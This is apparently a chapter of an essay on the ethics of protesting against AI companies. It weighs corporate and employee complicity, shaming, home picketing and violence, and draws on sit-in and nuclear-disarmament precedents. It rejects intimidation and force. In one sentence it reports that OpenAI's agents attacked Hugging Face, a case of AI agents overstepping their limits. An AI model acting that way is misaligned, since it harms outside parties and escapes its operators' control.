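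Segregationists said the students holding sit-ins were attacking private property. They cited a 1939 Supreme Court decision that had condemned a sit-down strike at a steel company as a violent seizure, even though the company had broken the Wagner Act. Lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) replied that the sit-ins were a form of speech. They also argued that the state was involved even when an owner discriminated by choice, because police arrested the students and courts convicted them. The Supreme Court never ruled broadly that owners had to serve everyone, but it found for the protesters in all but four of 81 sit-in cases, according to *From Labor Sit-Downs to Civil Rights Sit-Ins*. In 1964 Congress banned discrimination by private businesses that serve the public.

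The students thus protested against both a company and the law that protected it, and the protest at the company helped to change the law. AI protesters can likewise object to both the company and the government. An AI company chooses to take the risk, and the government allows it to and sends the police when protesters block the door.

But the students were asking for something a shop manager could do that afternoon. They also had a complaint against each shop that refused them, whatever other shops did. An AI company's share of the danger, however, depends heavily on what its rivals do.

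### Why not go to the government?

*The Missing Condition in John Rawls' "The Justification of Civil Disobedience"*, an essay in an undergraduate law review, argues that protesters should target the lawmakers who allow a harm, not the businesses that take advantage of it. Its example is a protest against a small burger chain that succeeds in changing carbon emissions policy. The essay concludes that the protest would be unjustified because the chain's owners and staff would suffer for a policy they didn't make.

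This argument is persuasive for a small burger chain, which has to accept the rules as they are. The largest AI companies can influence the rules more easily. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, for example, backs Leading the Future, the political network that supports candidates who favour AI. A company that helps keep its industry unregulated can't excuse itself by pointing out that it obeys the regulations.

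Protest against a company also threatens majority rule less than it may seem. A law that permits smoking doesn't oblige anyone to smoke, so campaigners who press a restaurant to ban it override the owner, not the voters. Similarly, the law lets Anthropic build more capable systems but doesn't require it to, so protesters who persuaded the company to stop would not have overturned a law. The case would be different if Congress had debated a moratorium and rejected it because it wanted American companies to go ahead. A blockade that stopped them would then prevent what the majority had chosen.

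The remaining objection is practical. Only a government can bind every company in a country, and if one company gives in to protesters, its customers, staff and investors can move to a competitor.

### The race

AI companies can go further and argue that it would be dangerous for a careful company to stop. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. If the careful one wins, there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and if the careless one wins, there is a 20 per cent chance. The overall risk is 15 per cent. If protesters force the careful company out, they raise the risk of the disaster they fear to 20 per cent.

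These figures are invented, and the conclusion assumes that the careless company behaves the same way whether or not it has a rival. Without one, it might test its systems for longer and bring its risk down to 12 per cent. Forcing the careful company out would then lower the overall risk from 15 per cent to 12. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. The careful company may not stay careful either. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, told International Business Times UK that Anthropic's stock market listing could add to the pressure to keep its lead.

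A company might also argue that it can't be causing the danger if a rival would create the same danger without it. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a cause, and Lim lists several views without choosing between them. On one view, an activity causes an injustice if it makes the difference when background conditions are held fixed. If those conditions include every rival's research, one company's work may make little difference. On another view, an activity is a cause if it belongs to the smallest set of activities that together bring the injustice about. This view fits AI better if the danger comes from racing, because no company can race alone. Each leading company is then part of the cause and can't excuse itself by citing its rivals.

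The race objection therefore does little to show that a company has been wrongly accused, but it can be a strong reason to doubt that making one company stop alone would help. It applies more to some protesters' demands than to their actions, since an hour's sit-in doesn't slow a company enough to help its rivals.

Protesters can avoid much of the objection by asking a company to promise to stop on condition that its competitors do too, as Trazzi asked of Google DeepMind during his hunger strike. In the example, if the careless company refuses, the careful one carries on and the risk stays at 15 per cent. If it accepts, both stop, so the promise can't make things worse unless one side cheats.

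One difficulty is that a company could announce a pause and continue in secret. A pledge to stop once every competitor in the world has stopped would also be weak, because one small start-up could keep it from taking effect by continuing. A useful pledge would name the rivals that have to stop and the evidence that would show they had. Companies would probably need governments to check this evidence, and competition law may restrict what rivals can agree among themselves, but a company can publish the terms of its own pledge without waiting for others.

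### What happened when people challenged companies

Stop AI's experience gives some support to people who would rather target governments. Wynd Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF in June 2026, after her conviction, that the group was turning from AI executives to San Francisco's legislators. The change had begun before the judge ordered her to stay away from OpenAI, and the group had already demonstrated outside City Hall. She hoped to win over every supervisor, starting with the board's president, whom she knew from her teaching days.

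The supervisors could pass a resolution or pressure the state, but they have no authority over a laboratory in London or Beijing. The objection to targeting one company also applies to targeting one city, and to a lesser extent one country, since a rival abroad could carry on. Only an agreement between governments would bind everyone the protesters are worried about.

Stop AI kept targeting companies, and five months later its members rallied outside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who spoke at the rally, said that "the companies are the problem" but still wanted Anthropic's help in winning a ban. Protesters who agree with him can pressure a company to help bring about a law.

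Executives have made this approach easier. In 2026 leading AI companies endorsed calls to pace development while they continued to build, and OpenAI's chief scientist favoured binding rules. Their position can be sincere, just as a shopkeeper can sincerely want a law that closes all shops on Sundays and still open on Sundays until it passes. But we would doubt his sincerity if he never wrote to his representative about the law, or if he paid for a campaign against it.

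*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* provides the best evidence about how organisations respond to such pressure. The researchers used a public database of AI incidents, two earlier reviews and the news to find 43 cases in which people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. The cases include lawsuits, complaints to regulators, employee protests and campaigns against data centres.

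Most organisations resisted. Some denied responsibility, as Air Canada did when it claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Others denied or played down the harm, defended the system as the best choice, kept information secret or argued that people had no right to challenge them. Organisations also made small concessions and delayed larger ones. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a flawed formula for setting disabled people's care budgets, but still hadn't fully done so by 2026.

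Challengers won quickly when the harm had already happened, one organisation had clearly caused it, and that organisation had an easy alternative. Students protested against an algorithm that had marked down British school-leavers, and Britain dropped it the same year. Challengers did badly when they warned of future harm and asked an organisation to give up something central to its business. The researchers count the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments as one of these cases. They suggest that such challengers may make more progress if they first gather evidence and win procedural safeguards, such as access to records.

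The study can't show how often protest succeeds, because the researchers chose varied, well-documented cases rather than a random sample. They also didn't test whether breaking the law helps. But a demand that Anthropic stop its research has both features associated with failure, while a demand that it publish its safety tests has only one.

Legal action can make a company change its conduct if the law can be enforced against it. After authors sued under American copyright law, Anthropic agreed to compensate them and destroy datasets of pirated books. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, has largely avoided paying fines from European regulators because it has no office or assets in Europe. Companies sometimes act before a law compels them, though. Character.AI restricted children's use of its chatbots after pressure from the press and regulators, while lawsuits against it were pending.

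### When a company is a fitting target

A company is a fitting target for protest if it has something like public power, meaning that its decisions seriously affect people who can't avoid them and no accountable body effectively controls those decisions. The few companies that might build superintelligence plausibly have such power, unlike a firm that pays to use their chatbots.

The company must also know about the danger, or have no good excuse for not knowing. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose existential risks, so it can't claim to be surprised by the protesters' complaint. A landlord who rents offices to an AI company may know no more about the danger than anyone else. Whether a company's knowledge makes each employee responsible is a separate question.

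Protesters should ask for something the company can do itself, such as publishing its test results, making a conditional promise to stop, admitting outside inspectors or supporting a law it says it wants. They shouldn't ask it to ratify a treaty, which only governments can do. But they can still blame a company for giving up its power to do what they ask. Google withdrew from one military AI project after its employees protested, but it later signed a contract with the Israeli government that prevents it from withdrawing services.

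These conditions make a company a fair target of protest, but they don't justify every form of protest. Chaining Anthropic's door would still need a stronger justification than standing outside with a banner. A protester whose only demand is a treaty would do better to protest at a government building, where some officials might be able to negotiate one.

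## Whether AI researchers share the blame, and what protesters may do to them

Protesters who sit down at an AI company's door will meet its staff long before its chief executive. They might meet a researcher who trains the company's models, a colleague who tests those models for dangerous behaviour, and an office worker who books the meeting rooms. Even if the protesters are right that the company is wrongly risking everyone's lives, they still need to know how much each of these people is to blame, and what they may do to someone who is partly to blame.

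### Taking part in someone else's wrong

All three could say that the company would do the same without them. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz tries to answer this excuse in his book *Complicity*. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account by a friend of his, discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew started a fire that killed tens of thousands of people. If 999 aircraft had flown, as many people would have died, so each airman could truthfully say that he made no difference. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, none of the airmen is responsible for the deaths.

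Kutz concludes that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz's friend thinks nobody should accuse an individual airman of homicide, but that the airman, unlike a man who spent the war at home in Iowa, should feel regret, examine his own conduct and perhaps work for peace with Germany.

The principle depends on what a person intends to take part in. The researcher who trains the models intends to help build more powerful AI, while the office worker intends to book rooms. Kutz's friend also thinks that someone who chooses to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people is morally involved. On that view, a person who bought Anthropic shares on their first day of trading may bear more blame than the company's receptionist.

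In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin distinguish people who commit a wrong together from people who contribute to somebody else's. A getaway driver is one of the bank robbers, but a shopkeeper who knowingly sells them masks is complicit in the robbery. In a short summary of the book with the same title (2017), they say that each robber bears full responsibility for the robbery, whereas complicity comes in degrees.

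They even propose a formula, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility, which depends on whether she acted freely, knew that she was contributing and knew that what she contributed to was wrong. B is how bad the wrong is. C is the size of her contribution, which is larger if the wrong couldn't have happened without it, if the contribution was close to the harm, or if nobody can reverse it. S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

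Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows how they combine. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal, but he has no choice, so R is zero and so is his blame. Someone who dislikes the robbers' plan can still be to blame for helping, because the first half of the formula doesn't depend on S. B matters in every case, because a company's staff aren't complicit in anything if its gamble is defensible. Protesters therefore can't be more certain that an employee is to blame than they are of their case against her employer.

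### Three jobs

The researcher who trains the models has the most to answer for. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, argues in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that building larger models probably does more than any other work to hasten the most powerful systems. She also knows about the danger, since her own company's prospectus describes it. She can leave, and although she may lose shares if she does, losing money isn't like being threatened with violence. A colleague whose visa depends on the job has some freedom to leave, but less than she does.

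The researcher may even be closer to the getaway driver than to the shopkeeper. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* treats a scientist who improves facial recognition as a contributor to whatever others later do with it, but treats consultants who install such a system for an oppressive regime as joint wrongdoers. The researcher may be more like the consultants, because she is building her employer's planned system rather than publishing an idea for strangers to use.

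The safety researcher is harder to judge. She probably understands the danger better than anyone else at the lab, which raises her responsibility, but she is trying to prevent it. Her work can also have effects she didn't want. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. It made models easier to control, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell.

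Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) is an unusually frank account of joining an AI company despite serious concerns. Carlsmith, a philosopher, left a large charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He therefore can't plead ignorance, though he doesn't share the purpose of racing ahead. A review of Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* in *Ethics & International Affairs* explains that, in their view, complicity is sometimes the best choice in a bad situation. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the Nazi war effort while he protected more than a thousand Jews. Someone in that position isn't necessarily acting wrongly, but she "has a case to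 answer".

The office worker bears almost no blame. She may know about the risks from the news, but her contribution is tiny and remote, and she may not be able to afford to quit. Some other jobs outside the laboratory carry more blame. 80,000 Hours points out that people who promote products or attract investors also speed the company up, so a sales manager who wins a huge contract may contribute more than a junior engineer.

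### The employees' defences

The most common defence is that someone else would do the job. 80,000 Hours replies that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and that high salaries suggest such people are scarce. If the next candidate would have done 90 per cent as much, the researcher still adds a tenth of her work to the total. By common sense, it is also wrong for a locksmith to open a stranger's house for burglars, even if another locksmith was available.

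The defence does weaken the case for driving individual researchers out. If a company can replace a researcher within a month, her departure achieves little. Fifty colleagues who jointly refused the work would be much harder to replace, so protesters have more reason to help employees organise than to single one out.

Other employees borrow the companies' argument that it is better for careful people to build dangerous AI than to leave it to the careless. There is some evidence for this. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's 2023 policy on managing the risks of more capable models with prompting similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But staff at every company can believe that theirs is the careful one. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises them all against joining a leading AI company, argues that "the pace is set by the most reckless driver" and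 notes that many safety-minded people have already left OpenAI. A newcomer would have to win influence and then use it against her employer's financial interests, while most of her friends and colleagues thought the company was right.

The strongest defence of working at an AI company is that some safety work needs access to the newest models, which outsiders don't have. Insiders can also warn the public. The essay answers that companies tend to use safety research to make better products, that senior staff will see the worst evidence first, and that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. These are good reasons for a new graduate to doubt that she'll be the one to raise the alarm, but they don't show that nobody should be there to raise it. The essay also credits the companies with some landmark safety research.

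An employee who relies on this defence should be able to name something she learned that outsiders couldn't have learned, and something that would make her resign. Carlsmith accepts that the time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone. He also decided to accept company shares for now, though he admits they could bias his judgement about that decision. An employee who gives up the shares has a better claim to be there for safety's sake, although her salary and like-minded colleagues can bias her too.

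### Coxon and the July letter

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had the job that carries the most blame. He spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He then moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to the Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”* (RMF24). When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

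He still had shares in OpenAI. On 9 November he called them "blood money" in a talk at Stanford University, but said he was reluctant to part with them because he liked money. People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to give everything he made from them to AI safety organisations, according to AFP (2026).

Coxon's lost Anthropic shares are good evidence that he believes what he says, but not that his former colleagues are guilty. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, and that he was worried about what competition would make it do later. He thinks Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe nobody else will behave responsibly, so they feel they have to build the technology themselves. He considers this a mistake, but a person can make it in good faith. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026)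 reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, but Hubinger stayed at the company.

Coxon assigns blame quite narrowly. He told AFP that ordinary people should keep using chatbots, though their subscriptions help pay for the research. But in his resignation message, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, he asked fellow researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway or use the moment to demand different conditions.

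In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The letter warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set the pace of automated AI research but, as *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out, they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

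By Lepora and Goodin's formula, the letter suggests that the signatories know what they are contributing to, since they say they see the danger and went back to work the next day. A hostile reader could treat this as a confession, but the letter also suggests that many of them don't share the purpose of racing at any price. Signing was also easier than resigning, since Anthropic publicly supported the letter and its chief executive signed it. So the letter is decent evidence that fear of losing control is common inside the companies, but weak evidence of how much any one signatory would sacrifice. Nor can anyone infer much from it about the employees who didn't sign. If campaigners use the signatures to assign guilt, fewer people will probably sign the next letter.

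### From leaflets to shaming

If AI researchers are partly to blame, protesters are entitled to criticize them in some ways. Handing out leaflets, the mildest form of protest, is acceptable even if the recipients are guilty of nothing, since they can read the leaflet or throw it away.

Protesters who appeal to someone's conscience ask more of that person, so such appeals suit people who have a real choice about their work. *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'* (Waite, 2025) reports that during the 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, several researchers from the company and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, and one came out to ask what the protest was about. Many others looked at the ground and walked past. They were entitled to do so, and protesters who followed them down the street would no longer be appealing to their consciences.

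Criticising someone by name is fair when he has a public role or has joined the public argument. A protester can say that a chief scientist's research is reckless, or that a researcher's published defence of his company is wrong, as long as she describes his conduct accurately and lets him answer. This does not apply to a junior engineer who has never spoken in public, and protesters who object to her project can name the company and the project instead.

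Shaming goes further, because it is meant to lower someone in other people's eyes whether or not he changes his mind. An executive who lied to a regulator may deserve it. But whoever starts an online shaming can't control how many people join in, so someone with a small share of the blame may receive a punishment fit for the chief executive. Coxon gave up the money after people ridiculed him, which could count in favour of ridicule. However, he had already resigned and called the shares blood money, so the people mocking him were holding him to a standard he had stated himself. A researcher who sees no problem with her work is more likely to learn from ridicule that it is safer to say nothing.

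Protesters can check whether they are persuading or intimidating a researcher by asking whether the tactic would work just as well if she were certain they were wrong. A leaflet would not, but an anonymous message mentioning her daughter's school would, because it works by making her afraid. A boycott can also work on a company that disagrees with the protesters, but it threatens sales, not anybody's safety.

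### Protest at someone's home

In 1985 opponents of abortion held several mostly orderly protests outside a doctor's house in Brookfield, Wisconsin, sometimes in groups of more than 40. The town then banned picketing at people's homes, and in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988) the US Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. The majority read it as banning only protests focused on a particular house, so opponents of abortion could still march through the neighbourhood, knock on doors and send letters. The Court thought a town could protect people from unwelcome crowds outside their homes because they have nowhere else to go to avoid them.

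The ruling settles what an American town may forbid, not what is wrong where no ban exists. Its reasoning still applies to protests against AI researchers. A researcher can get away from a protest at her office by going home. If the protesters are on her lawn, her children and neighbours have to put up with them too, though they had no part in her work. Few people would pass by, so the protesters would reach few people except the family.

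AI companies have offices, shareholder meetings and public events, so protesters don't need to go to anyone's home. One could object that office security makes the home the only place to confront powerful people. William Brennan, one of the dissenting judges, thought the town could have limited the numbers, hours and noise of the protests instead of banning them. A quiet, brief gathering outside a chief executive's house would be much easier to defend than one outside an engineer's. But since the petrol bomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, a family looking out of the window can't easily tell a vigil from a threat.

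### The Huntingdon campaign

Publishing private details, such as a home address or a partner's workplace, is worse than standing outside a house. It adds nothing to the argument, and once the details are public, nobody can take them back or control who uses them. The British campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals, illustrates the danger.

In 1997 a television documentary showed staff at Huntingdon Life Sciences mistreating dogs, and two of them were later convicted of cruelty. Activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty in 1999 to close the firm. They held lawful marches and stalls, but some also intimidated employees and people at the banks, insurers and suppliers that dealt with it. Targets received threats and hoax bombs, and neighbours received letters falsely accusing managers of abusing children. In 2001 attackers beat the firm's managing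 director outside his home. A British court jailed seven people in 2009 for conspiracy to blackmail, with sentences of up to 11 years. In the United States, where the campaign's website had published employees' addresses, a jury convicted six activists in 2006.

The campaigners had a stronger complaint against some individuals than AI protesters have against almost anyone, because viewers could see a worker hit a dog in a way that nobody can see a researcher cause an extinction. Seeing the abuse didn't justify threatening the worker, let alone an insurance clerk who had never been inside the laboratory.

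Intimidation led banks and insurers to cut their ties with the company. But the Bank of England then gave it an account, the government insured it, and in 2005 Parliament created new offences to protect animal research. The company was still operating when the campaign ended in 2014. Governments that regard AI as vital to their economies and armed forces would probably protect an AI company at least as firmly.

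### Why blame doesn't justify force

Threatening violence is wrong for most of the same reasons as violence, even if the person making the threat never means to carry it out. To justify either, protesters would have to show that the AI researcher they target has lost her ordinary right not to be attacked.

People can lose the right not to be harmed. If a gunman is about to shoot a crowd, a bystander may injure him to stop it. Philosophers who study defensive harm usually explain this by saying that he is responsible for an unjust threat, that force is needed to stop it, and that the force isn't excessive. Blame alone isn't enough to justify force. If the gunman drops his weapon and surrenders, he is still just as guilty, but the bystander may no longer hurt him.

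Unlike with the gunman, people dispute whether the researcher's work threatens anyone's life, and she may reasonably believe that it makes them safer. Her contribution is also remote, because a catastrophe would require managers to decide to train the system, testers to miss the danger or be overruled, and governments to fail to intervene. Each of those steps gives protesters an alternative to acting against her, such as going to the testers, the press or the legislature.

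Someone could reply that even slight responsibility is enough when the alternative is that billions of innocent people die. The idea isn't absurd. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that a careful driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian may be liable to defensive force. The driver has hardly done anything wrong, but he chose to drive and the pedestrian did nothing. On this view, if the harm has to fall on one of them, it should fall on the driver.

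But the pedestrian in that example can save herself by stopping the car. Hurting a researcher wouldn't prevent the harm, because the company would replace her and carry on. An attack that can't avert the harm is at best punishment, not defence, however terrible the harm is, and private citizens have no authority to punish people whom no court has convicted. Attacking a retired executive who did more than anyone to start the race would be just as useless, though he may deserve far more blame than the researcher.

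It would also frighten the people inside the companies who are closest to speaking out. Coxon's resignation message had drawn more than 115 million views by the day after he posted it, a far larger audience than any blockade of an AI company has reached. A researcher considering the same step has to trust that campaigners will treat her as someone who changed her mind.

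## How far protest against nuclear weapons is a precedent

Wynd Kaufmyn had been to jail over nuclear disarmament before she blockaded OpenAI. The two causes have a lot in common. In 1961, as now, protesters believed that a new technology could end civilisation. The United States and the Soviet Union were racing to build more nuclear weapons, and many people thought it would be dangerous for either side to stop alone.

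Experts also disagreed about the danger. Oskar Morgenstern, an American defence expert, thought a thermonuclear war was more likely than not, while the physicist Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, accused the philosopher Bertrand Russell of "very greatly exaggerating" the risk. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* surveyed expert opinion in the early 1960s and found general agreement that neither side would be easily tempted to start a war on purpose, and that an unintended one could be an enormous catastrophe. This agreement did not settle how likely an accident was.

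### Russell and the Committee of 100

Russell was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), whose leaders rejected civil disobedience. In September 1960 he planned to praise direct action at a CND rally. According to CND, colleagues talked him out of it because they feared it would hurt their chances of winning a vote on disarmament at the Labour Party's conference. The next month he resigned to lead the Committee of 100 with the clergyman Michael Scott.

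In a declaration printed in Hansard (1961), Russell, Scott and two others demanded that Britain reject nuclear weapons and scrap an agreement to base Polaris missile submarines there. They also asked scientists to refuse to work on the weapons.

Russell defended the Committee's lawbreaking in an article for the New Statesman in February 1961. He noted that the Allies had punished Germans for obeying atrocious orders, and thought a democratic government could give such orders too. Voters couldn't judge nuclear policy, he argued, because officials and newspapers misled them. For example, the Prime Minister had promised that there would be no accidental war, although radar operators had mistaken flights of geese, and once the moon, for Russian missiles. Russell thought that reporters were sure to cover illegal protests, while CND's marches were no longer news, and that if everyone who opposed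 the policy joined in, they could make it impossible to carry out. The magazine's editors printed the article but said they disagreed with his assumptions and his tactics.

Russell hoped to make a policy unworkable, much as Stop AI does, and the Committee came much closer to having enough people to do it. Police arrested more than 800 people at a sit-down in April 1961 and more than 1,300 in September, when at least 12,000 demonstrated in central London. Russell was in jail by then, because he and 31 other members had refused to promise a court that they would behave for a year. He told the court that they had turned to civil disobedience "only step by step and with great reluctance," according to The Texas Observer's *Some Required Reading* (1961).

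The Committee of 100 didn't change British policy. After a court jailed five of its younger members for 18 months over a plan to breach the Official Secrets Act, many of the original signatories resigned. Support fell further after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Committee disbanded in 1968. But Cobelens, in *The Committee of 100*, credits it with giving later activists a model of how to organise. More than a thousand arrests in one day didn't change the government's position, which is discouraging for Stop AI, whose sit-in at Anthropic led to four arrests.

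### A small chance every year

Russell also argued from probability. In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), he wrote that humanity might survive for a while by luck, but "good luck cannot be expected to last for ever". He gave no yearly figure in the book, but an invented one shows how the argument works. If the chance of nuclear war were 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for fifty years would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, leaving a 64 per cent chance of war. Even at 1 per cent a year, the chance of war within fifty years would be about 39 per cent.

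Russell's own forecasts imply similar rates. In 1958, according to International Socialist Review (1958), he gave humanity an even chance of lasting another 40 years, which works out at a risk of about 1.7 per cent a year. In 1963 he told Playboy that the odds were three to one against humanity surviving the century, or about 3.7 per cent a year.

A government might neglect a danger that its citizens should fear, because a prime minister can easily leave a 2 per cent annual risk to the next one. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues that each generation may do the same until the catastrophe happens. But the sum is a better argument for a determined campaign than for an illegal one. At 2 per cent a year, five more years of lawful campaigning would carry about a 10 per cent risk of war. That is alarming, but a protester should still accept it if the lawful campaign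 is more likely than a sit-down protest to end the danger.

The calculation also assumes that each year's risk is independent of the last. Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* disputes this and compares history to loaded dice, because the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides and so made war less likely in 1963. Russell could accept this objection, since he called disaster practically certain only if nations kept control of their own armed forces.

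There has been no nuclear war in the 65 years since he wrote, but this doesn't show that he exaggerated. If the risk had been 2 per cent a year, we would have had a 27 per cent chance of avoiding war for that long. If it had been 10 per cent, the chance would have been about one in a thousand, so the lack of a war is strong evidence against a risk that high. The engineer Martin Hellman argues similarly in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody can tell a 1 per cent yearly risk from a 2 per cent one, but that 1 per cent a day is clearly too high and one in a million a year is too low.

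Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so each year without nuclear war is evidence about the danger they pose. AI protesters can't use history in this way, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of what would happen once it did.

Historians now have better evidence about the risk than Teller or Russell's readers did. *Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's "Early Warning"* (Perkins, 2014) argues that declassified records of accidents show Russell's fears were "wholly justified at the time". In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and all but one of the safety mechanisms on one of its hydrogen bombs failed. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip falsely signalled that 2,200 Soviet missiles were incoming. Perkins has edited Russell's letters and is an admirer, but the accidents are on record. A sceptic could reply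 that the last safeguard held each time. Still, the protesters were right that officials were hiding how often things went wrong.

### Right about the danger, wrong about the remedy

Russell's earlier proposals are a warning to anyone who reasons from catastrophe. Between 1945 and 1948 he repeatedly suggested that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. According to Lackey's (1984) reconstruction in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, Russell reasoned that if both sides got the bomb, they would probably fight a terrible war one day, so it would be better to risk a smaller war while only one side had it.

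Russell's plan depended on the United States winning quickly, which it probably couldn't have done. It had at most fifty atomic bombs in 1948, and none of the bombers in a practice raid that year completed the mission as planned. Lackey thinks an attack would have massacred Russian civilians and left the Soviet army occupying Western Europe. Russell couldn't have known the size of the stockpile, which was secret, but when someone questioned him, he answered that people who knew had told him the war would be short. Perkins denies that Russell urged the West to attack, but Russell said in 1959 that he would have been prepared to carry out the threat.

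Russell later compared the two governments to reckless young drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve first. The comparison showed that a policy could work for either side alone but kill both if both followed it. Lackey admires the comparison but thinks Russell overlooked how deterrence could become more stable. By the late 1960s each side could strike back even after a surprise attack, so neither gained much by attacking first. Lackey credits much of this stability to nuclear submarines, which the Committee of 100 had wanted removed from Britain.

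The Committee's defenders could answer that a steadier system may still fail eventually. But the Committee's example suggests that protesters can be right about a danger but wrong about what increases it. Someone who blocks the entrance to an AI company might keep out researchers who would have made the next AI system safer.

### Greenham Common

In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Educated people again took both sides. When Michael Howard, an Oxford professor, wrote to The Times calling for Britain to revive civil defence, the historian E. P. Thompson replied with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive* (1980).

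On 5 September 1981 a few dozen activists arrived at the air base at Greenham Common in Berkshire, where Britain planned to put some of the missiles. Four women chained themselves to the fence. Physics Today's *Voices from a feminist antinuclear encampment* (2024) reports that they demanded a televised debate with a representative of the Ministry of Defence. The demand fits Markovits's view that protesters may break the law to make a democracy discuss an issue, but not to dictate the result.

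The protesters then set up a camp, which soon became women-only. In March 1982, 250 women blockaded the base and police arrested 34. On New Year's Day 1983, some of the women held hands on top of a missile silo. The missiles still arrived later that year. Dworkin had these missiles in mind when he doubted that civil disobedience over policy could be justified.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished this class of missile. The first missile left Greenham in August 1989 and the last had gone by 1991, according to History Hit's *The Greenham Common Protests*. The protest camp stayed until 2000.

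### Who got rid of the missiles?

The historian Martin Shaw thinks the protests contributed decisively to the treaty, according to doc.surf's *Greenham Common Women's Peace Camp*. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said the Greenham women had influenced his decision to meet President Reagan at Reykjavik in 1986, where the two came close to a much larger agreement. One of Reagan's advisers said the Americans had copied their "zero option", a proposal to remove all such missiles from both sides, "straight off the women's banners". The Week's *The women of Greenham Common and their legacy 40 years on* reports both remarks, but it also reports the view that Margaret Thatcher, who helped to arrange the summit, did more than the protesters.

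Neither remark settles the matter. Gorbachev had reason to flatter Western peace campaigners, and a slogan can supply the wording of a proposal without being the reason the other side accepts it. Supporters of the deployment can also argue that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only because NATO had installed some to trade. If so, stopping the deployment in 1983 would have delayed the treaty.

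Bromley and Rosenberg's *After Exterminism*, written soon after the treaty, describes the movement's part in it as ambiguous. The treaty met the demand that had united the movement since 1979, but they thought the American government still wanted nuclear superiority. An article in openDemocracy gives part of the credit to the women and part to scientists, whose prediction that a nuclear war would cause a global "nuclear winter" had shocked Gorbachev.

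Even if protest helped, it is hard to say that lawbreaking did, because hundreds of thousands of people marched lawfully in Western European cities during the same years. A politician who noticed public anger would have been responding to both the marches and the camp. AI protesters, including PauseAI, therefore can't cite the treaty as proof either that blockades work or that marches are enough.

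One of the women writes in Chatham House's *Date with history* (2023) that they "accomplished a lot but not enough". Nine countries still had more than 12,000 nuclear weapons between them, and the treaty had collapsed in 2019.

### Damaging weapons and waiting for the police

Activists in the Plowshares movement, which takes its name from the prophet Isaiah's call to "beat swords into plowshares", have gone further than the women at Greenham by damaging military equipment. These acts are uncivil because they are destructive, but the activists accept the consequences and wait for the police to arrest them.

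In June 1999 Angie Zelter, Ellen Moxley and Ulla Roder boarded a support barge for Britain's Trident nuclear submarines in a Scottish loch. *Listening to the Lord Advocate's Reference* (Nicholls, 2001) reports that they threw computer equipment overboard and called the police. At their trial in Greenock they argued that they had acted lawfully to stop a crime, because international law forbade Britain to deploy Trident. The judge, Margaret Gimblett, told the jury to acquit them. Peace Magazine's *The Lord Advocate's Reference* reports that prosecutors had declined to rebut the women's claim.

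Lawyers disagreed about Gimblett's decision. Wallace (1999), in *How the "Trident" sheriff got it wrong*, thought she had departed from Scots law and "allowed her heart to rule her head". A reply in the same journal, the Law Society of Scotland's *Jumping the gun*, defended the acquittals partly on the ground that the protest was a last resort. Zelter had campaigned for years and had helped persuade the United Nations to ask the International Court of Justice whether nuclear weapons were legal.

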